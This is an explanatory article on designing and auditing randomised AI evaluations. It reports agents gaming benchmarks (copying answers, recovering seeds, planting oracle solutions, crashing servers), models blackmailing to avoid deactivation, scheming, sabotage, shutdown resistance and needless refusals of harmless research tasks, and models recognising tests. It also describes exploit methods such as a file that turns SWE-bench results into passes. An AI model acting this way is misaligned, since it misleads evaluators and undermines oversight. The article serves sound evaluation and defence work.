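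Models often choose 42 too. Gu and colleagues mainly studied whether language models can make random choices, and found that they are bad at it. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100 without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B always gave 42. When Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions, they tended to make C the correct answer. Three Gemini models also had to pick one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, in 1,024 separate runs. Each model inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker targeting it would have succeeded 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if the choices had been even.

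If an evaluator lets a language model write the test, and the model picks the "random" values or the seed, the values may be easy to guess. Letting the model use code does not always solve the problem. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write code to draw the numbers, the programs usually set no seed, and the environment that ran them kept producing the same results. The experiments did not test whether other models detect and exploit such patterns.

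### How often agents do this

The bandit task shows that an agent can recover a seed and how much it can gain by doing so. It does not show how often agents try, because Shao and colleagues built it as a probe to check whether their audit could recognise this kind of shortcut. The fluid-flow case was not a deliberate trap, but it is a single episode that developers chose to report, so it does not show how often this happens either.

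In their audit, Shao and colleagues used a language model to examine records of agents' work on existing benchmarks, and they break down 352 runs with misleading scores by the source of the shortcut. In 303, the agent had used a publicly available answer. Only 7 involved patterns in a generator, and none involved hidden values inferred from feedback.

These counts probably make generator shortcuts look rarer than they are in randomised tests. Most of the 352 runs seem to come from Frontier Science, a set of research problems whose solutions agents could find in published papers. Frontier Science accounts for 331 misleading runs in the audit, and none of its shortcuts involved a generator. If all 331 are among the 352, the 7 generator cases make up a third of the remaining 21 runs.

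The audit may also have missed some cases. In a check against 38 runs that people had labelled as copying from a source, it found 29. The researchers consider generator shortcuts the hardest kind to detect, because the code looks legitimate to anyone who doesn't know how the generator works. The number of these shortcuts that the audit misses is unknown.

The drone game figures are the closest we have to a rate at which agents find hidden values, since they cover 13 models and many runs. But they cover only one leak, which was in plain text and which an agent could come across while using the simulator normally. Far fewer agents might make the effort to reconstruct a seed.

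## Varying the scenario in tests of a model's behaviour

Evaluators use the term *propensity* for what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. For example, a model that handles a shop's billing can work out a bill with or without the discount, but whether it would quietly leave the discount off because the manager told it to depends on its propensities. Evaluators test models for propensities such as deception, sabotage, flattery and overstepping instructions.

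The parameters are now the customer's name, the model's role, the amount at stake, the tools the model has (it might be able to email the owner) and the wording of the manager's request. No formula can determine whether the behaviour occurred, so a person or another language model, the *judge*, reads the transcript and decides. The result is the proportion of transcripts in which the behaviour occurred. Like a score on a mix of usual and unusual discounts, this rate depends on how often each kind of scenario comes up, so the evaluator should report how it varies across scenarios as well as the average.

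### How Bloom generates scenarios

Writing scenarios by hand is slow. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that generates them from a fixed description of a behaviour. The evaluator puts the description in a configuration file, with example transcripts if there are any. The developers call this file a seed, but unlike the seed of a pseudo-random generator, it gives different scenarios each time. Language models then carry out four stages:

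1. *Understanding.* A model reads the description and writes an account of how the behaviour works and why it matters.
2. *Ideation.* It invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the model under test.
3. *Rollout.* It acts out each scenario, playing the user and making up the results of any tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its limit.
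4. *Judgment.* A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models and four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favouring itself when acting as a neutral judge. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and the rates mostly varied little between sets.

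To validate the judge, the researchers hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Of the judges they tried, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which helps when the result depends on a threshold. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using these two models' mistakes.

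They also tested whether Bloom could detect a known difference. They instructed Claude models to show ten quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily more enthusiastic, and hid the instructions from the judge. For nine of the ten quirks, Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the same models without instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour as strong as an explicit instruction produces, but weaker evidence that it can detect rare or subtle behaviour.

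Bloom can also make variants of its own scenarios. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten scenarios and four altered versions of each. Like variants of a template, these give a less precise rate than 50 separate scenarios would. When the researchers compared variants of the same scenario, the scores varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale. This is partly because five scores can average 9.5 out of 10 only if all are high. But five scores averaging 5 could all be 5, so the wide spread there suggests that small differences between variants of these scenarios can raise or lower the score considerably.

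The model that acts out the scenarios also affects the result. With GPT-5 in this role, the models with and without the growing-enthusiasm quirk differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points when other models had the role. An evaluator comparing several models should therefore use the same model to act out the scenarios for all of them.

### When a small detail changes the rate

A single added sentence can change how often models comply with a harmful request. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, both unchanged and with four different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests. The rate fell to 12.2 per cent when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2 per cent when it mentioned that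 a grader would assess the response.

The other two framings barely changed the average, but they had large effects on particular models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant change when a language model judged the responses. Scoring them with a simple keyword search found only one, so a crude scoring method can make behaviour look more stable than it is.

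Compliance fell about as much when a sentence in the prompt said the situation was real as when one said it was a test, so models' belief that they are in a test may not fully explain why they behave better. Either sentence may have made the models more cautious by drawing attention to the consequences of answering.

Larger changes have appeared in a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, in which an AI agent at a fictional company faces deactivation and can blackmail the person responsible. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes a test of seven smaller models. Adding three lines that allowed the agent to use all available information, including personal information, raised the blackmail rate from 18 to 68 per cent for Ministral 8B and from 28 to 61 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. A model could read these lines as permission, so the change is not entirely incidental. A follow-up,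 *From 8B to Frontier*, covered 22 models with 100 runs per condition. In one scenario, 100 runs are enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points, but they are weak evidence of what the model would do at a different company under a different threat.

Even a number in the instructions can affect a model's behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* varied the stated probability of an audit from 0 to 95 per cent in the instructions for a scenario of this kind. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 points across three models as the stated probability rose. An evaluator who tested only at 95 per cent would get a much more reassuring result than one who tested only at zero.

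Removing a tool can have a similar effect, though perhaps for a different reason. In a summary of research on *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge, Elstner reports that removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59 to 7 per cent. This could mean that the tendency is fragile, or that the agent lost the means to act on it. To tell which, the evaluator should check whether the agent could still have carried out its plan without the tool.

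It is hard to predict which details of a scenario will affect a model's behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers built each scenario from four parameters: the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the work would change the model itself, and whether the model worked alone. They found no sabotage by any of the four models, but two often refused to help. The purpose of the research strongly affected refusals, while removing the threat to the model made no overall difference.

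In the same study, the language model running the scenarios sometimes changed a parameter that should have stayed fixed. It changed a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of offering teaching advice, and the models under test sometimes refused. Reading a sample of transcripts from each condition is the surest way to notice such changes.

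In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied four parameters across 400 scenarios and five agents. They found that giving the agent an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most. However, they kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during development, so the scheming rates will be higher than in an unfiltered set.

Varying the details can also change the form of the misbehaviour, so the judge needs rechecking on the variants. *Prism* reports that small changes to GPT-4.1's prompt in the blackmail scenario made it use indirect methods, such as asking an ally to make the threat. The test's scorers missed these cases because they counted blackmail only if the model mentioned the compromising information in an email to the victim. An apparent fall in the blackmail rate could therefore come entirely from the scoring.

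### Measuring whether the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. The model need not identify the specific test, though Claude Opus 4.6 did identify BrowseComp. In the blackmail experiments, Anthropic found that the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This correlation may not be causal, because a model already inclined to refuse may be more likely to call the scenario a test.

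One way to measure models' awareness of being tested is to count how often they mention it unprompted. In the research-assistant scenarios, Souly and colleagues found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. These include passing mentions, after which the model often carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. Such counts are also likely to be too low because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

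The other method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark for this in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine models in the 2025 study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

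For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues collected 746 newer transcripts and chose the most effective questions for each model, because a question that works well on one model can fail on another. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The results also depended partly on which model's conversations were used as the real transcripts, since six models all judged those with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Asking models directly probably overstates their awareness in ordinary use, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

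Developers also report on models' awareness of being tested in their system cards. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the share of cases where the model mentioned a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite two cards from April 2026. The Claude Mythos Preview card supports the point that a model can recognise a test without saying so. The Claude Opus 4.7 card reports that changing the model's internal signals of awareness altered its safety-related behaviour. This is stronger evidence that awareness affects test results than a correlation would be.

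### Whether new details hide the test

Rewording a prompt can make a test harder to recognise, but the effect is inconsistent. Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions that asked models to judge whether they were under their developer's oversight. Of 36 models, 13 became significantly less accurate, while some others improved. The average fall was 5.1 points.

A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could still distinguish test prompts from real ones after the rewording, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports probes that could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models it covers. The models may therefore have retained information about the difference even when they answered wrongly.

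But probes can respond to a prompt's format rather than its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. When she rewrote user requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. After training on both kinds of prompt in both formats, it misclassified only 7.2 per cent. This is a problem for methods that use a probe to make tests more realistic. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes generating seven rewrites of a prompt and keeping the one that a probe rates most like real use. This procedure may mainly select for informal layout.

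These experiments mostly used short prompts. No published experiment seems to have changed only the names, roles or company in a longer agent scenario and measured awareness before and after. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed much more than these details.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft four versions of each step of a scenario. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts, the first model revised them twice, and the copy picked the one it judged most realistic. The researchers then showed the tested model the full test transcript alongside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which it chose the test. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test half the time.

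| Model | Standard scenarios | Revised scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 |

The revisions helped, but every model still identified the real conversation at least 74 per cent of the time. The gains may be smaller in practice, because the same model guided the revisions and judged the result.

A model may recognise a scenario as a test from its plot, whatever the details. Souly and colleagues took ordinary coding tasks from their own staff's work and ran them in their test environment. The models could barely distinguish these from real sessions, with the best reaching 62 per cent accuracy. Sabotage scenarios in the same environment remained easy to recognise, and the models often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject, which new names would not change. Souly and colleagues point out that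 this matters less if a model would be equally suspicious of real tasks of the same kind. That argument is weaker when the dangerous situation rarely occurs in real use.

Making the plot less obvious can change what the test measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues found more concerning behaviour from three models in the revised scenarios, but less from GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing when no human was available. The revised scenarios no longer created that situation, so the drop in GPT-5.5's rate does not measure how awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour.

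*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes another approach, in which evaluators continue real work sessions with an agent, then check whether the added part makes the session look less realistic. To test the effect of surface details, an evaluator could run each plot with several sets of names and roles, then run different plots with the same names. If the model's awareness of being tested varied with the plot but not the names, more renaming would be unlikely to reduce it.

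### Comparing models across different scenarios

Anthropic published the methods behind its blackmail scenario, so a later model may have learned to behave well in that scenario without becoming less likely to blackmail people elsewhere. New scenarios guard against this, but they make models harder to compare. Bloom's simulated user also adapts to each reply, so two models that start from the same scenario can still face different tests.

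Suppose model A misbehaves in 20 of 100 scenarios and model B in 30. If each model was tested on its own randomly generated set, the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If both were tested on the same 100 scenarios, and B misbehaved in the 20 where A did plus 10 more, the standard error is only 3 points and the difference is statistically significant.

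Rankings can also depend on the generator's settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, then repeated the ranking with different Bloom settings. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting, so that result is fairly secure, but the order of the other three models is not.

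Bloom can give every model the same single message, which allows an exact comparison but excludes behaviour that develops over a longer conversation. A fixed set of messages that stays in use for years can also become as familiar as any other benchmark. An evaluator with enough budget can run one fixed set on every model and generate a second set for each new round of testing, running earlier models on both. If a new model improves on its predecessors only in the fixed set, familiarity is a likely explanation.

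## Keeping the randomisation secret and checking that it holds

Changing a task's values achieves little if the model can find the new values, or the answers, without doing the task. An evaluator can prevent this in several ways, but each makes the test more expensive, less informative or harder for outsiders to check. The evaluator also needs to test these protections, because a model that uses leaked information can get the same score as one that does the task well.

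### Protecting the seeds and the answers

The first step is to use seeds that nobody can guess. Modern operating systems have a source of random numbers designed for cryptography, and a 128-bit seed from it is long enough if the generator uses all of it. Shao and colleagues recommend such a source for tasks like their bandit test, where one agent guessed 42 as the seed. This takes almost no effort, but the evaluator has to store each seed so that a disputed test can be re-run, and keep it where the model can't read it.

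The second step is to judge the model on many hidden seeds. *EdgeBench* adopted this for tasks that involve chance, after an agent tuned a walking controller to the one episode the judge always ran. Judging 100 episodes takes about 100 times as much computing as judging one. An agent that can submit hundreds of times may also fit its controller to a fixed set of 20 hidden seeds. Drawing new seeds for every submission prevents this but adds luck to each score, so if the agent keeps its best score, that score tends to be inflated by luck. The evaluator can avoid both problems by asking the agent to choose a final submission, then scoring it once on unused seeds.

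The third step is to limit feedback. Suppose a model has to submit answers to 100 hidden shop questions, and the judge reports the size of the error on each. Answering £0 every time reveals all 100 bills at once, because each error is the bill itself. If the judge reports only the average error, the model can still work out each bill by changing one answer at a time to a very large number and seeing how the average moves, but this takes about 100 submissions. Rounding the average to the nearest pound would leave each bill uncertain by up to £50, and a limit of 10 submissions would protect most of the bills. *EdgeBench* reduced or combined feedback that could reveal hidden answers, limited the number of submissions and added waiting times between them. These limits are a particular drawback there, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well agents learn from feedback.

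The fourth step is to prevent the model from accessing answers, labels and the generator's state. In *EdgeBench*, the agent works in a container (an isolated software environment) with the task files but no hidden tests. The system copies each submission into a second container, runs the hidden tests there, returns only the permitted feedback and deletes the container. This takes more engineering than running everything in one place, and it still fails if the checks rely on anything the agent can change. In one task, the anti-cheating check skipped a folder of baseline programs. An agent put a solution there that used an oracle, a program that already gives the right answers, and scored 0.980, while the best submission that used the intended method scored 0.121.

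After finding such problems during development, *EdgeBench*'s developers revised or removed the affected tasks and extended the checks to other folders that agents can write to. They also blocked network access for tasks whose answers might be online. They don't claim these changes stop every attack.

Exposed answers seem to be common. Shao and colleagues examined the 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work, and found a possible shortcut in 24. In one of these tasks, the agent had to train the smallest possible neural network to predict outcomes in a simple board game, but its working environment contained the test answers. A program could have copied the answers and reported that it needed no network, though they did not establish that the agent did this.

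Labels need the same care as files, as the scenario name in CausalGame showed, and so does any information that the test environment retains. In a Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to write a program to fight other programs in a simulated computer. It faced each opponent for 100 rounds in a row and could store information between rounds. The agent's program tried two strategies, recorded which won more often and then kept using that one. Shao and colleagues recommend clearing the memory between rounds and varying the opponents, since the task was meant to test the design of a single robust program.

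The fifth step is to retire seeds after use. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a model accessed over the internet receives the full question every time, so its provider can store the question and later train on it. Retiring seeds stops the provider from benefiting from stored answers, but not from training the model on similar questions. Later models also face different instances, so their results are harder to compare with those of earlier models.

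### The same seeds or fresh ones

Giving every model the same seeds makes comparisons fairer and more precise, as with shared variants and scenarios. Fresh seeds can require many more instances to reach the same precision. Suppose a walking controller's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points. Differences in terrain difficulty that affect every controller equally have a standard deviation of 16 points, and everything else has a standard deviation of 12 (16² + 12² = 20²). If two controllers walk over the same 25 terrains, the shared effect of terrain cancels out when their scores are compared. With fresh seeds, each controller would need about 70 terrains for the same precision.

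Using fresh seeds for each model leaks less, because questions stored from one model's test do not reappear in another's. A reasonable compromise is to test all the models in a round on the same seeds, close together in time, and then retire those seeds. If one or two of the earlier models are still available, they can be tested again in the next round, and comparing their scores across rounds shows whether the new instances are harder.

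### Letting outsiders check a secret test

If the seeds are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator changed them after seeing the results. A *hash function* can solve this problem. It turns any file into a short string, called its fingerprint, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. For a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

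1. Before the test, the evaluator puts the seed, the generator's code and its settings in a file and publishes the file's fingerprint.
2. The evaluator runs the test.
3. Afterwards, the evaluator publishes the file.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint, compare it with the published one, and regenerate the instances.

The seed has to be long, because anyone with the rest of the file could find a short seed by trying every possibility and comparing fingerprints. Publishing the file also exposes the generator, so an evaluator who wants to keep using it could instead show the code to an independent auditor and publish only the retired instances.

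A fingerprint doesn't prevent the evaluator from choosing a favourable seed beforehand. If a favoured model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the best of 50 seeds will typically be 6 or 7 points above its average. To rule this out, the evaluator can announce that the final seed will combine the secret one with a number that nobody yet knows, such as the result of next week's lottery.

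Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They give the SAT, an American university admissions test, as a precedent. For a randomised evaluation, the evaluator could publish the capability claim, sample instances and the results of checks on the generator, while keeping current seeds secret. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator about anything they can't inspect, which is a concern if the evaluator also sells services to the developers it tests.

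### Secrecy as an incentive to train broadly

Hiding part of a test can also affect what developers train their models to do. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models evaluation as a game between an evaluator, who wants models that are useful to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. In this game, the tasks are random, rather than the numbers in them. For example, shops might need help equally often with discounts, VAT, refunds and currency conversion, while the evaluator has questions only on discounts and VAT.

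The evaluator first announces how they will choose the tasks and calculate the score. The developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator has, so it chooses the model with the highest expected score given its beliefs about them. The evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes the result. Either side may be unaware of some tasks that matter.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of discount and VAT questions, the developer gains nothing by improving the model's handling of refunds. If the evaluator draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best to train for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is. A developer that considers all four kinds equally likely will train for all four, even though the evaluator has no refund questions. Secrecy therefore helps only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. It has no effect if the developer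 correctly guesses that the set contains only discount and VAT questions.

Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how much usefulness society loses compared with the best possible model:

loss ≤ 4*B* × *D*

*B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. *D* is the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance, calculated by adding the differences in probability and halving the total. If the developer expects the four kinds of task 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of the time, *D* is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*. If it expects 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent, *D* is 0.3 and the limit is 1.2*B*, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed *B*.

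Repeated testing reveals which tasks the evaluator has. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and sees *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, the limit on the loss becomes 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 4 in each round, this limit no longer guarantees anything after 33 rounds. Drawing fewer tasks per round reveals them more slowly but makes the scores noisier.

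The evaluator can counter the leak by continually finding gaps in the test and shifting it towards them, for example after users report failures that it missed. If the evaluator replaces a share *ρ* of the mix of tasks each round, and scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of *σ*, Truong and colleagues suggest drawing

*k* = *σρN*/(√(*ρN*) − *σ*)

tasks. For 400 possible tasks, a replacement rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this gives only 2 tasks per round. A score based on 2 tasks would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points, so few leaderboards could follow the formula. It adds the variance of the score to the estimated loss with equal weight, and an evaluator who needs to rank models would put more weight on precision.

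To illustrate the theory, the researchers estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They then simulated a developer with a fixed amount of capability to divide among those skills. The evaluator knew only 90 of 400 tasks, and those 90 used four of the skills. When the evaluator published the tasks, the developer specialised in those four skills. With random tasks, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society.

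In a simulation of 200 rounds, the loss from leakage grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. When the evaluator also corrected gaps, the loss rose and then fell. The losses were small, about 0.006 or less, compared with roughly 0.25 to 0.55 for the models' usefulness in the first simulation. The researchers did not train any language models, and they chose the developer's beliefs themselves. The experiment illustrates how the incentives could work, but it is not evidence that real developers respond this way.

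### Checking for leaks before the test

An evaluator can look for leaks by writing a program that sees a task's incidental details but not the part that requires the skill. In the shop question with a hidden discount, the program could see the number of boxes, the price, the file name and the question number, but not the earlier bill that reveals the discount. With four equally likely discounts and no leak, it should guess correctly about 25 per cent of the time. Over 400 instances, chance will rarely take its score outside 21 to 29 per cent. If it scores 40 per cent, the generator must be linking the discount to something visible, perhaps by giving larger discounts on larger orders. A small trained model can find links that nobody thought to check for, provided that the evaluator tests it on instances it hasn't trained on.

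An even simpler baseline is to submit nothing. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends running this baseline on every task and treating any score above zero as a fault. Shao and colleagues found that one empty summary of a book chapter received full marks, even though the benchmark's own check had flagged it as invalid.

If the evaluator suspects a particular regularity, they can remove it and see whether the score falls. For the causal-discovery task that always listed causes before effects, this means shuffling the variables. Testing the same submitted program on shuffled data shows whether it relied on the order. To see how well the agent can do without that help, the evaluator has to run it again from the start.

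### Using another model to search for flaws

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find flaws that benchmark developers have missed. It directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for eight known kinds of flaw, and write a program that gets the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. The program must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

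BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them. SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code, so a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically could change every result to a pass. The public code for NetArena, a network management benchmark, included all 5,000 questions for one of its applications, with their answers.

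When another coding agent repaired the flaws, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then found new exploits in the repaired versions, and the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10 per cent on these four and zero on two. The other benchmarks were harder to repair because of basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

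A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. BenchJack also shows what an attacker could do, rather than what models do in ordinary tests. None of its eight kinds of flaw is specifically about a predictable generator, so the evaluator of a randomised task should also ask the attacking model to predict the seed or hidden values from the information that the tested model will see.

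### Auditing the results

After a test, HackDetect, the audit method that Shao and colleagues developed, checks whether a flaw affected the scores. It looks in the record of each run for the same three things as in the bandit case: an exposure, the agent's use of it, and a resulting overstated score.

A program first picks out suspicious events, such as the agent opening a private file. A language model, GPT-5.5 in most of the audit, then judges each event and cites the evidence. Further checks confirm that the evidence exists and that the affected work received credit. Exposure alone does not count as cheating, since in one AutoLab task the agent could have read the expected results but wrote a genuine program instead. An effect can also occur without cheating, as with the empty summary.

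The researchers, not the language model, calculate *G*, the size of the effect on the score. They do this when they have a suitable comparison, and they report five cases.

| Case | With shortcut | Without | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty chapter summary | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Solution in *EdgeBench*'s unchecked folder | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 |
| Fluid-flow answers recovered from feedback | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
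| Causes listed before effects | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 |
| Answers copied from research papers | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

These values come from a few cases where a comparison was possible, so they don't show how large the effect usually is. The comparisons also differ in quality. The last one compares runs that closely matched the source papers with the remaining runs, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

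To test the audit's accuracy, the researchers labelled 53 runs on Frontier Science by hand. Of the 31 runs that HackDetect flagged, 29 involved copying from a source, a *precision* of 0.94. It caught 29 of the 38 runs that involved copying, a *recall* of 0.76. The precision would be much lower where cheating is rare, because HackDetect also flagged 2 of the 12 honest runs. At the same rates, if 10 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, it would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 165 others. That estimate is rough, since 12 runs is a small sample and HackDetect made no mistakes on 21 labelled runs from another benchmark. Still, a person should read the record before treating a flagged run as cheating.

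The audit's headline figure for AutoLab, 66.7 per cent, is the share of tasks with an exposure, including tasks that the agent solved honestly. For five other benchmarks, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates are weak evidence about the benchmarks as a whole.

### CAISI's advice on cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results in 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specified security flaw, at least 4.8 per cent of runs succeeded by crashing the server instead. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, at least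 0.3 per cent succeeded by finding answers online. CAISI found four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

Reading a few transcripts will usually miss behaviour this rare. If 0.3 per cent of runs involve cheating, a random sample of 100 has about a 26 per cent chance of including one. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends using several language models to review transcripts. The evaluator should give them the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. It helps to have the models flag too much at first, then have people check the flagged transcripts and refine the instructions. For a randomised test, the models could look for code that tries many seeds, or for good choices made before the agent had any evidence for them.

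Transcript review can also reveal ordinary faults. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found problems such as refusals and faulty tool use, which can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

CAISI also advises evaluators to close loopholes and state the rules precisely. It now runs coding evaluations offline, but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install software and visit approved websites. It suggests hidden tests with different values from those the agent can see, to help catch hard-coded answers. Its old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up any further information about the security flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target software's source code. The new instructions allow that download but ban looking up analyses of the flaw. Evaluators also need to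 enforce such rules by discarding runs that break them or counting them as failures. Otherwise, a model can score higher by breaking the rules.

CAISI recommends publishing transcripts, or at least the test's settings and how the evaluator reviewed the transcripts. CAISI discovered only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and they had not. Publishing every transcript would reveal the task instances, so an evaluator can release a representative subset or wait to publish until it has retired the seeds.

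### Questions to ask about a published result

A missing answer to one of these questions doesn't make a result wrong, but it limits what the score can support.

1. Which parameters did the evaluators vary, over what ranges, and how often did each differ from its usual value?
2. How did they choose the seeds, and who could see the seeds or the generator before or during the test?
3. Did all the models get the same instances? If not, does the margin of error allow for this?
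4. How much feedback did the models get, how many times could they submit, and did the evaluators report the best score, the average or a final score on new seeds?
5. What would an empty answer score, or a program that sees only the incidental details?
6. Did the evaluators shuffle or remove any regularities they suspected, and did the scores hold?
7. Who reviewed the transcripts, how many did they review, and what did they do with runs that used a shortcut?
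8. Can outsiders check the seeds, settings and at least some of the instances?
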